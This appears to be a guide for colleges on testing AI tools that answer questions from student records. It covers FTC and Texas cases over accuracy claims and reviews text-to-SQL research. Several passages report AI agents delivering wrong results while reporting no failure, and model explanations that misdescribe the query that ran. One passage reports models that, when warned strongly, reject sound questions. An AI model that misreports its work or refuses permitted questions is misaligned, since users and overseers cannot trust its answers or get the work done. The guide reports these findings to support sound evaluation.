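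Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports the company's objections that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and that no evidence showed a risk to the public. Pieces said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity, and that the industry had no common system. The attorney general's office could rescind the agreement after a year, on request.

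No court decided who was right. The attorney general's announcement included no measured error rate, and Pieces' reply included no count of checked summaries, so the case is poor evidence about how often the software erred. The settlement terms are more useful than the allegations because a college can ask any vendor for the definition, the method of calculation and the known limitations without waiting for an investigation.

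### A 98% that came from the wrong text

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has a much better documented case. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on material including blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't built the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it with their test results. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, which made up most of what Workado's customers submitted, the best accuracy in the students' tests was 74.5%, and the model recognised only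 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado hadn't tested the model on such text itself.

The last two percentages measure different things. If they came from one test of 100 AI-written and 100 human-written texts, the model would have correctly identified about 53 of the AI texts and about 96 of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of about 74.5%. When the FTC announced the proposed order in April 2025, it gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. Both statements are true of the product's ability to spot AI text, but not of its accuracy as the complaint defines it.

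The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Buyers can apply the same standard. The 98.3% figure came from a real test, but the FTC still treated the claim as deceptive because the test did not match the advertised use. A vendor has the same problem if it tests its query tool on another company's sales database and quotes the result to a college.

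The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI without giving up on policing false advertising. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after concluding that the tool was not unlawful just because customers could misuse it (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In July 2026 it proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and comments closed on 31 July. Under the proposal, a wrong output is not in itself a violation, but a company may be deceiving people if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. A false promise of no hallucinations would fit that description quite closely.

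FTC enforcement can help organisations as well as individual consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over exaggerated AI marketing, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. The latest of these was against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which had sold advertisers an "Active Listening" service that supposedly picked up conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring them to pay $930,000 in total. The FTC also accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners, of making false claims. The resulting order gave certain school customers 60 days to cancel their contracts, according to Everything-PR.

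Enforcement is slow. Workado's accuracy advertisements ran until about June 2024, and the FTC's final complaint is dated August 2025. A college that relied on such a claim would have spent more than a year making decisions based on it by then.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

The best-known independent test of a no-hallucination promise concerned lawyers' software. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), most of them at Stanford University, tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote just over 200 legal questions, which included ordinary research, questions that depended on a particular court or date, requests for simple facts, and questions with a false premise that a good answer would correct. They registered their method in advance so that they could not adjust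 it to suit the results.

The researchers checked each answer and counted it as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. In one example, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion-law standard from a 1992 case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong.

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database. But the two legal products were very different to use, because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. That means more than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations.

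Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, since it sold another tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, for questions like these. The researchers replied that they had requested access to that tool but had not received it. The company then provided access, and the revised study found a hallucination rate of 33% for the tool, about twice the rate for the product tested first. Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis said it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations were real.

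Both replies have some merit. A set of questions with deliberate traps will produce more errors than a typical working day, and the study cannot show how often lawyers met such errors in practice. LexisNexis' reading of its slogan is also literally correct. But under that reading the slogan covers only links, and most people who read "hallucination-free" would have expected it to cover answers.

These rates come from tests of early 2024 software and are weak evidence about products on sale now. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results on about 200 legal research questions, in which ChatGPT and three specialist products scored between 74% and 78% overall and lawyers scored 69%. The two studies used different questions and scoring, and Vals AI didn't test the Lexis and Westlaw tools, so comparing the results doesn't give a rate of improvement. They do suggest that a buyer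 should discount old results, good or bad, and ask for a test of the current version.

### Questions to send the vendor

These questions are best sent in writing before the demonstration, because the vendor chooses the questions and data used there. The sample answers are invented.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is one output in your accuracy figure, and how many did you check? | "One complete answer to one question. We checked 400, and 14 were wrong." | "We're over 99% accurate." |
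| What do you count as an error? | "Any wrong figure or unsupported statement, whatever the cause. We list minor errors separately and include them in the total." | "Our product doesn't hallucinate." |
| Where did the questions and data come from? | "Staff at three colleges had asked them in their normal work. We ran them on those colleges' own records. The list is attached." | "We test on thousands of real-world scenarios." |
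| Who decided whether an answer was right? | "Two analysts at each college, who worked out the answers before seeing ours. They disagreed on six, and we say how they settled them." | "A second AI verifies everything." |
| Which version did you test, and what has changed since? | "Version 4.2, in September. We changed the language model in November and have repeated half the test." | "We're always improving." |
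| How did you count questions the software declined? | "It declined 22 of the 400. Nine of those had an answer in the data." | "It only answers when it's sure." |
| May we see the answers it got wrong? | "Yes, all 14, with the cause of each where we know it." | "That's proprietary, but we can show you some success stories." |

Vendors often respond to such questions by describing safeguards, such as cited sources, a semantic layer or human review. Some of these will make the college's own checks easier, but describing them doesn't answer the question of how many errors still get through. If the vendor says it has never measured this, the college knows it will have to do the first test itself.

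## How software that queries student records gets answers wrong

A college needs to know where wrong answers arise to design that test, and knowing this also helps it judge the safeguards that vendors describe. The question "What is our first-year retention rate?" illustrates most of the weak points.

Colleges in the United States usually define the retention rate as the share of first-time, full-time students who enrol again the following fall. Suppose 2,000 such students started at a college in fall 2025 and 1,500 of them returned in fall 2026. The retention rate is 75%. If the college had 9,000 students in total in fall 2025 and 6,480 of them returned, the share for all students is 72%. Some of the students who didn't return had graduated, so the 72% figure isn't a good measure of how many students the college lost.

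### One question, five figures

The language model first has to interpret the question. The database's structure, meaning its list of tables and columns, doesn't show that the college leaves part-time and transfer students out of its retention rate. The planning office knows this, but the model can only guess unless someone has written it down. If it guesses correctly, it might write this query:

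```
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(DISTINCT b.student_id)
             / COUNT(DISTINCT a.student_id)
FROM census_enrollment a
LEFT JOIN census_enrollment b
  ON b.student_id = a.student_id AND b.term = 'Fall 2026'
WHERE a.term = 'Fall 2025'
  AND a.entry_type = 'First-time'
  AND a.study_load = 'Full-time';
```

The `LEFT JOIN` keeps students who did not come back, so they still count in the denominator. The database returns 75.0. Without the last two conditions, the same query covers all 9,000 students and returns 72.0. Both versions run without an error message, read real records and divide correctly, but only the first answers the question. A plain `JOIN` would drop everyone who left and give a retention rate of 100%. That mistake is cruder but less dangerous, because any dean would notice it.

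The model also has to choose which tables to query. A college fixes its official enrolment on a census date, often a few weeks into the term, and may keep that frozen count in one table and live registrations in another. Suppose the query takes the second fall's enrolment from the live table as it stood on the first day of classes. Forty students who registered but dropped out before the census date would count as having returned, raising the rate to 77%. At MIT, several queries can often answer the same question, according to *BenchPress* (2025), partly because its tables overlap in meaning. Local terms such as "J-term", MIT's one-month January term, add to the difficulty.

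Joining tables is another source of error. Suppose the query joins a table of majors, which has one row for each major a student has, and counts rows instead of students. The 200 students with two majors, 180 of whom came back, are then counted twice. An error of this kind turned the dean's 3,412 returning students into about 55,000, but here it increases both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate barely changes.

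| What the query counts | Returned | Started | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time, full-time students on the census dates | 1,500 | 2,000 | 75.0% |
| All students on the census dates | 6,480 | 9,000 | 72.0% |
| First-time, full-time students, with double majors counted twice | 1,680 | 2,200 | 76.4% |
| First-time, full-time students, with the second fall taken on the first day of classes | 1,540 | 2,000 | 77.0% |
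| First-time, full-time students, with both falls taken on the first day of classes | 1,560 | 2,080 | 75.0% |

The last row is right by accident. Using the wrong date in both years adds 80 students who left before the first census. The two mistakes cancel out here but may not next year.

After the database calculates a figure, the language model writes the answer and can misdescribe what the figure measures. For example, it might write "75% of our students came back" when 75% is the correct rate for only some students and the rate for all students is 72%.

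Published tests suggest that the early steps often go wrong, though the rates depend heavily on the database. *BEAVER* (2024) is a set of test questions built from real queries and three organisations' private databases, including education data. According to *NIFT-SQL* (2026), the best systems using GPT-5.2 reach 10.8% accuracy on BEAVER's current release, and giving them the right tables and columns roughly doubles accuracy. The answer keys in such test sets contain some errors, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) tested six frontier models on 410 data tasks, and the best model got 66% completely right. Those tasks also involved long documents and video, so they were harder than a retention question in some ways, but all six models were less accurate on tasks that required joins.

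### Writing the definitions down

A semantic layer is meant to prevent wrong interpretations by supplying the right ones. HelioCampus' slides *Decoding the Hype* (2024) show how this works for the question of how many students were enrolled in fall 2024. The software adds instructions to the user's question: which table to use, what each row represents, what the columns are, and some example queries. HelioCampus calls the layer necessary for accurate and consistent results.

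The clearest experiment on this also comes from a vendor. Rumiantsau and Fokeev both work at Cube, which sells semantic layers. Their paper, *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), tested three models on 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the database structure and once with an added document of definitions and rules. The models had one attempt each time and could not see the results of their queries. The document is described as 4 KB long, but its 8,969 characters would take up about twice that. One question was excluded because its reference query needed too much memory.

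| Model | Database structure alone | With the document | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document helped a lot, and it made more difference than the choice of model did. Much of the gain came from facts that nobody could work out from the table and column names. In this database, "sales" meant online sales by default. The inventory table held a daily copy of the stock, and without the document the models often added all the days together, getting totals about 1,000 times too high. The same error could occur at a college that stores a daily copy of its enrolment. The models also got "last quarter" wrong, because they counted back from the present day when the data ended in 2009.

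Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Many of the missed questions needed percentiles, correlations or complicated multi-step queries that the document didn't cover, and a few were ambiguous. Each model also got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, though chance differences between runs could explain part of that.

The analyst who wrote the document knew the database, and a college's own gain would depend on how well its staff write the definitions. One of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marked the answers in a separate session. It applied the same rules with and without the document, so the improvement is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

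The document in this experiment was only advice, which the models could ignore. Some products enforce the layer by having the model pick from defined measures and using ordinary code to turn its choice into SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared this approach with letting the model write SQL directly. They work at dbt Labs, which sells such a layer. As Rumiantsau and Fokeev summarise the results, accuracy on a set of insurance questions rose from 90.0% to 98.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 84.1% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Failures with the enforced layer were usually refusals to answer, while failures with direct SQL were wrong numbers presented confidently.

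An enforced layer can answer only the questions someone has built it to handle. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* reports that the layer scores 0% on questions that need joins it cannot express, whichever model uses it. A model that writes SQL directly will attempt those questions and is sometimes right. When a figure is for an accreditor, a refusal is much better than a plausible guess, because an analyst can then calculate the figure.

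Enforcement does not always raise accuracy, though. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a semantic-layer system whose translator turned the model's choices into SQL. The system had topped a public ranking with 94.15% accuracy on one set of questions. The researchers replaced the translator with a lookup that showed which table and column each business term referred to, and let the model write the SQL itself. Across 332 tasks and three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3.5), the lookup did better in all eight comparisons, clearly in six. This may be partly because the translator could join only directly connected tables. The study measured right answers and did not compare kinds of failure, so it doesn't contradict dbt Labs' point about refusals. It does mean that products advertised as including a semantic layer can behave quite differently.

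### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Models have improved since the Cube experiment, but a newer study suggests they still often write the wrong query when a request leaves out details. In November 2026, *FlinkEval* (Gliozzo, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues) tested GPT-6-Astra on 600 database questions in several wordings. When the request spelled out every table, filter and calculation, 79.5% of the model's queries matched the intended one. When the request used ordinary business language and left details out, only 27.0% did. Adding the three most useful missing details raised that to 51.3%.

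The researchers also had the queries judged by a looser standard, whether each was an acceptable reading of the words in the request, and 74.8% of the queries for the vague requests passed. So for nearly half of these requests, the model wrote a sensible query that was not the one intended, which is the same kind of error that produced the college's 72%.

The study used databases that process a constant stream of new data, unlike most student records. AI models wrote the questions and judged the answers, and GPT-6-Astra was one of the judges. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a college's tool will be wrong. The gap between them is more informative, because writing better SQL doesn't help when a definition is missing from both the question and the database.

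A careful analyst would ask the dean which students to include, and UC San Diego's design has the software do the same. But models often fail to detect that a question needs clarifying. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a flaw into each of 1,800 sound questions, such as an ambiguous term, a contradiction or a reference to data that did not exist. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 detected 49% of the flaws, the best result of the 16 models tested, and GPT-6.1-Sol detected 42%.

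Warning a model that a question may be flawed helps it detect errors, but too strong a warning can make it reject sound questions. When the instructions mentioned that a question might contain errors, GPT-6.1-Sol detected 72% of the flaws and accepted 91% of the sound questions. When they stated that the question *was* flawed, it detected 93% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 35% of the sound questions. If a tool never asks a follow-up question, it is probably guessing, but users will soon get annoyed and ignore a tool that challenges everything they ask.

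### Checks while the software is working

Another approach is to have ordinary code check each step to catch mistakes before they spread. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a system called RADAR to do this. They compared it with DS-STAR, an existing agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps and runs code along the way). In the main comparison, both systems used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 data-analysis tasks.

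DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the tasks. In 405 of those runs, or 70%, it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. The researchers sorted such silent errors into five types, all of which could affect the retention rate:

- **Wrong scope or selection:** the software counts all 9,000 students.
- **Wrong transformation:** it joins the tables so that double majors appear twice.
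- **Wrong calculation:** it averages the rates of five departments without allowing for their sizes.
- **Wrong output:** it reports the number who returned when the dean asked for a rate.
- **Fabricated or unsupported data:** it fills in a missing term with made-up numbers.

RADAR makes the agent declare each operation in a fixed form, including the tables it will use and the name of the result. It records what the agent has seen in those tables, and code checks each proposed operation against that record. If a query selects rows where the country is "United States", and a complete list of the values in that column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns the list. If the agent has seen only a sample of the column, RADAR skips the check, because the missing value might appear in the rest of the column.

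RADAR also rejects a query that combines two tables without saying which rows belong together. In one task, DS-STAR tried to place two top-five rankings side by side but paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a neat table of 25 rows. RADAR stopped the same operation before it ran. When a filter or join returns nothing, RADAR keeps the result, since an empty result is sometimes correct, but points out possible causes.

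Across all the tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, 29% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It failed to deliver a result 24 times, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. The checks explain only part of the improvement, because RADAR also searches the files more carefully before it starts. It made 377 silent errors with the checks, feedback and repairs switched off, and 409 with the careful search switched off.

The remaining errors are mostly the ones a college should worry about. Among delivered results, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but scope and selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Code can detect a query that conflicts with the data, but a query that counts all 9,000 students conflicts only with what the dean meant. The check for unpaired rows would also miss the double-counted majors, because that query does match students by their ID.

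### When the explanation and the query disagree

Many products explain in plain English how they got an answer, and a dean who can't read SQL may rely on that explanation. But the language model writes the explanation, so it can describe a query limited to first-time, full-time students when the query that ran included all students.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, asked in three ways. In one version, the model had to summarise its planned steps before writing the query. Of those queries, 83 ran, but an automated checker found that the answer agreed with both the query and the stated steps in only 67 cases. In the other 16, the summary could have misled a reader about what the software did.

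The researchers also checked whether correct answers came from faulty queries, as with the accidental 75% in the last row of the retention table. Depending on the version, between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came from a query that failed the check. These shares are uncertain because the model got only 20 to 24 answers right in each version, and for one version the plausible range runs from 32% to 77%. The checker can also reject a valid query that gets the same result in a different way. Still, a right answer is weak evidence that the query behind it was right, so it is worth storing the query and asking the question again for another year.

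### When the software accepts a bad result

Even when a model makes sensible choices, one of its tools can return a wrong result, perhaps because a nightly data transfer failed or the data dictionary is two years out of date. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) created such faults on purpose. They left the source tables alone and altered what the tool returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. No error message appeared, but the agent could have found the mistake by looking at the table again.

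On 118 tasks, a GPT model had success rates of 92% to 99% without the faults. With them, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software around the model. In a smaller comparison that named the model versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually handled the faults better than GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-35B, but it also adopted some of the wrong results.

Vendors often say that their software double-checks its answers. In tests of double-checking with Claude Haiku 4.5, a single attempt at the faulty tasks succeeded 89% of the time. Starting again raised this to 100%, while asking a second run to verify the first answer raised it only to 90%. Starting again worked well partly because the fault affected only the first result, so the second attempt could read clean data.

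Another experiment varied the information given to the second attempt. With clean evidence, all 48 fresh attempts succeeded, as did 47 of 48 reviews of the first attempt. When the evidence was still wrong, every fresh attempt and every review failed. The experiment used tiny tables with planted faults, so the rates don't carry over to a college, but the mechanism probably does. If last night's transfer dropped 300 students, a second query on the same table will return the same wrong retention rate.

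### What vendors' safeguards stop

**Restriction to the institution's own data** is the safeguard behind K12 Insight's promise of answers "without hallucinations". It can keep out a national average from the model's training data or a figure from another college's website. It does not prevent the errors in the retention table, because all five rates come from the college's own records. It also does not stop the model from adding an explanation that the records do not support.

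**Source links** let a reader check an answer taken from a document, such as a school's term dates, and they expose invented sources. They are much less useful for checking a calculated figure. The correct query and the mistaken query for all 9,000 students use the same table, so their answers, 75% and 72%, would have identical links.

**A confidence indicator** depends on the method behind it, which the vendor should explain. Some methods have a model rate the answer, and others run the question several times and check whether the results agree. Either could flag an unusual request or an unstable query. But if a model misreads "retention" the same way every time, the results will agree even though they are wrong. A second model may not help if it judges only whether the query is a reasonable reading of the question. In the study by Gliozzo and colleagues, about three quarters of the queries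 for vague requests met that standard. A college can test the indicator by comparing how often answers marked "high confidence" and "low confidence" are wrong.

**A semantic layer** is the only one of these safeguards that directly addresses the 72% error. If it defines the retention rate and specifies the census table, and the software follows it, that corrects both the group and the date. It can also prevent the double counting by specifying that the majors table has one row per major. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, lists limiting the software's joins and filters as one of a layer's functions. But the layer doesn't prevent errors in terms that nobody has defined, and a wrong definition will give everyone the same wrong answer every time. Buyers should ask whether the product enforces the layer or merely shows it to the model, then try a question that the layer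 does not cover.

**A visible query** lets someone find errors that the other safeguards miss, though it doesn't prevent them. An analyst can see that the query lacks the conditions for first-time and full-time students, or that it reads the live table. The double counting is harder to spot, because the SQL looks normal to anyone who doesn't know how the majors table works. The display is useful only if it shows the query that actually ran, not a description of it, and someone on staff can read it. Even a correct query won't reveal that last night's transfer failed, so the analyst also needs to compare the number of students in the table with a count from the original student-record system.

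## Building a test with known answers

Even with all these safeguards, a college doesn't know how often the software gives wrong answers. To find out, the college needs test questions whose correct answers it has established independently of the vendor.

Vendors may offer a score that sounds similar but measures something else. In *Tursio Database Search*, Jain (2026) evaluated a product that answers questions about a credit union's database, while consulting for the company that makes the product. An AI model rated how relevant each answer was to the question, and the product scored 97.8% on simple questions and 89.5% on hard ones. None of the measures compared the figures in the answers with correct ones, so an answer that gave the wrong share of overdue loans could still have been rated relevant.

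### Making the key

A college already has some answers it can trust. It reports enrolment and degrees to the government, keeps a fixed copy of its enrolment data from the census date, and pays an outside auditor to check its accounts. People have argued over the definitions behind these figures and signed off on the results. But most of the figures are totals, which software usually gets right, and a language model may have seen the published ones in training.

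Certified figures are more useful as starting points. An analyst can write a query that reproduces the certified total exactly, say 9,000 students on the census date, and then add conditions until it answers something the college has never published, such as how many of those students were part-time and over 25. The rest of the work goes in this order:

1. Draw questions at random from the requests that staff sent to the planning office last year, and keep the original wording. Questions that analysts invent tend to follow the database too closely. In BIRD, a widely used public test set, the SQL is about as long as the question, but Jain found that in the product's own logs it could be 30 times as long, because staff leave so much unsaid.
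2. Write down the definition behind each question: which students count, on what date, from which table, and how much rounding is acceptable. If a request has two reasonable meanings, the key should accept either answer or require the software to ask.
3. Have two analysts work out each answer separately, with their own queries.
4. Take disagreements to the person responsible for the data, such as the registrar, and record the reason for the decision. Drop any question that nobody can settle.
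5. Keep the key from the vendor, which could otherwise write definitions to fit the test. The vendor can have separate practice questions. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may see the test questions anyway, so the college should replace them before the next test.

### What an audit of two public keys found

Even carefully written answer keys can contain errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two public test sets that researchers use to rank query-writing software. Each question comes with a supposedly correct query. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with published queries (62.8%).

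One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. Its note equates those grades with "K-12", and the query in the answer key ranks schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten. Software that correctly left out kindergarten could get a different answer and be marked wrong.

More than half of the faulty examples in each set involved a misunderstanding of the database. In one BIRD database, a code distinguishes schools from whole districts, but that column was described as "unuseful" in the documentation, and several queries ignored it. The audit also counted ambiguous questions as errors, which is reasonable for an answer key but makes the total larger than the number of wrong queries.

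The errors also changed the rankings. Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from the larger BIRD development set, corrected 48 of them, and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another fell from second to eleventh. Some of CHESS's correct answers had been marked wrong because they counted each person once, while the key counted repeated rows. But the corrections also made some questions clearer, so not all of the gain came from fairer marking. Of the 26 questions that CHESS newly got right, only 12 had a corrected query and no other change.

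Other audits have found different error rates. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, found errors in 34% of 200 random questions from the BIRD development set. They also list earlier estimates for BIRD and the original Spider set, which range from 7% to over 50% depending on the method and what counted as an error. BIRD's team revised the set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in the sample remained unchanged.

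A second analyst doesn't guarantee correct answers, since BIRD has errors even though its makers used two independent annotators and an expert reviewer. Two people who both think K-12 means grades 1 to 12 will agree on the wrong answer. The definitions therefore need to be in writing, so that someone who knows the subject can object to them. Disagreements are also normal. Before any discussion, the two reviewers in the study by Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of the queries they judged, and analysts who write their own queries from scratch will probably agree less often.

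### Using an AI reviewer

Jin and Zhu used SAR-Agent, an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's o3 model. It takes a question, the answer key's query and a description of the tables, then runs small queries to check one possible error at a time. After at most 30 rounds it writes a report, which human experts check. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 83% on BIRD Mini-Dev (228 of 274) and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow (70 of 79). The average cost per question was $0.44 on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider.

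Precision does not show how many errors a reviewer misses. SAR-Agent found 138 of the 161 errors (86%) that an earlier team had reported. But in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) applied an o3-based reviewer to about 2,500 BIRD training questions and had experts examine every question. The reviewer had caught only 24.5% of the errors, with 90.6% precision. The earlier team's list probably contained errors that were easier to find.

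Newer reviewers seem to do better. Zhou and colleagues combined the queries of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and caught 91% of the errors in their random sample, with 81% precision. On a larger set that also included known errors, the system did worst where two tables disagreed. It caught only four of those seven errors because all four models were working from the same faulty data.

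A college can use an AI reviewer as a third reader, after the analysts have finished. Zhu and Choi had each expert examine a question before opening the AI's report, so that the report would not influence them, and then had another expert check the correction. The second experts rejected 16.2% of the first corrections. A college can also use their checklist to confirm that each question in its answer key has only one reading, and that the query handles ties, duplicates and missing values properly and includes every condition in the question.

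Marking can expose further errors in the answer key. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends that a person review any query that runs successfully but fails the automatic marking, because the key is often at fault. Reviewing only these failures would favour the software, though, because the college would fix the key errors that lowered the software's score and leave those that raised it. Analysts should also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched the key.

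### Planted records

A wrong query can still produce a matching answer, such as a correct retention rate when two mistakes cancel out. Zhu and Choi measured how often this happened while training a model. A program searched for small databases on which the model's query and the answer key's query would give different results. It found one for 32.8% of the model's queries whose answers had matched the key. In one case, the model averaged the prices of a customer's items instead of the customer's order totals. The two averages were equal because the customer had only ever ordered one item at a time.

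Adding invented records can reveal the difference between such queries. Jin and Zhu changed the data for six of their 100 questions. One was about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stored lap times as text, which sorts 11 minutes before 2 minutes because 1 comes before 2. No lap in the data was long enough to expose this sorting mistake, so they added an invented driver who took 11 minutes. *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) describes a related way to test database software, which is to pick one row and write a query that must return it.

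A college can add invented students to a test copy of its database, each with an awkward feature such as two majors, a withdrawal the day before the census, or no recorded home state. Staff ask the software the same question before and after adding them. If two of four invented students should count, the figure should rise by exactly two. This is one of the easiest tests to run because nobody needs to know the true total.

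Planted records are also useful when a definition changes. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) tests models on old and new versions of the same measure, using some data where the two versions give the same answer and some where they don't. Suppose a college raises its threshold for full-time study from 12 credits to 15. If no real student takes 12, 13 or 14 credits, a query that still uses the old rule will pass, but it will give the wrong count once the data includes an invented student with 13 credits.

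Invented student records test only for the problems that somebody thought to plant in them. They must also stay out of the live database, where an invented student could end up in a government return or receive a bill.

### Tests that need no key

Some errors show up when answers to related questions conflict, even if nobody knows the right answer to either one.

*Parts must sum to the whole.* This test comes from research on database software. A condition in SQL can be true, false or unknown, so the rows in those three groups must add up to the original set. According to Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021), Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su found 175 bugs this way, including 77 logic errors. At a college, in-state students, students from elsewhere and those with no recorded home state must add up to total enrolment. The test detects dropped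 and duplicated records, but not a wrong population. If the dean asked only about first-years, a breakdown of all 9,000 students would still add up. The groups also must not overlap, so the test won't work on majors if students can have two.

*Rewording a question must not change the answer.* *SQLStructEval* (2026) tested several models on rewordings of 200 questions. For GPT-5-mini, at least one rewording changed the usual structure of the query for 180 of the questions, and the lowest count in any result was 73. Queries with different structures often give the same answer, so testers should compare the figures, not the SQL. This test detects sensitivity to phrasing but will pass software that misreads every version in the same way. The rewording must also keep the meaning, so "How many students came back?" can't replace a question about the retention rate.

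*Repeated runs must agree.* Staff ask the same question several times, each time in a new session, on unchanged data. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or the question is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence because, as Yang and Al Mamun (2025) point out in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, a model asked to answer again tends to repeat its first response.

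*A narrower filter cannot raise a count.* First-years on academic probation cannot outnumber all students on probation. If the software reports that they do, it has probably used different tables for the two counts or counted someone twice. The test catches few errors, since most are too small to push the narrower count above the broader one. It also applies only to counts, because a rate such as retention can easily be higher among honours students than among all students.

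Researchers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (2025) automates such checks for AI-written queries and reports F1 scores from 69% to 83%. An F1 score combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors caught, so a score below 100% means the checks missed errors, raised false alarms, or both. These checks can find faults in a product, but a pass doesn't establish the product's error rate.

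Most of these checks treat questions separately, but staff often ask a series in which each question depends on the last. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on data-analysis conversations averaging 33 requests. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a conversation. The later requests also relied on more of the earlier ones, so length alone may not explain the fall. A college's test should include some follow-ups, such as "now leave out the transfers" and then "go back to the original group".

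### Questions the data cannot answer

A test should also include questions that the software ought to decline to answer or ask the user to clarify. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a small university database. A request for the administrative staff in engineering cannot be answered because the database contains no staff records. A request for "recent courses" can be answered once the user says how recent.

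In a test of ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, the models treated about half of the ambiguous questions as if they were clear. When a model asked for clarification and a simulated user gave a relevant reply, the accuracy of its SQL was on average within 3 percentage points of its accuracy when the meaning was stated from the start. Testers should therefore prepare a reply to the obvious clarifying question and score the answer the model gives after receiving it.

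The choice of trick questions matters, because a vendor could score very well on a test full of questions that contradict themselves. When Lin and colleagues warned 16 models that a question might contain errors, the models on average detected 97% of the self-contradictory questions but only 24% of the ambiguous ones. Saxer's *Query Carefully* (2025) offers a better pattern, with 80 unanswerable questions, ten in each of eight categories. Some ask for information missing from the database, and others need outside knowledge. At a college, examples of these two types might be why students left and how its retention compares with a neighbour's.

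The test needs to pair each question that the data cannot answer with a similar one that it can. These pairs show whether the software guesses or refuses needlessly, but not whether it calculates correctly when an answer exists.

### Marking the work as well as the answer

*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that combines an answer key, repeated runs and an audit trail. The researchers, who work at Thumbtack, tested an assistant that answers business questions at a large online marketplace. For each question, the expert responsible for that part of the business writes down the required tables, dates, filters and steps, the acceptable range for the figure, and any claims the answer must not make. A second analyst approves the entry. The software then answers every question several times, in random order and in separate sessions,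 and the testers store each query, result, error and final answer.

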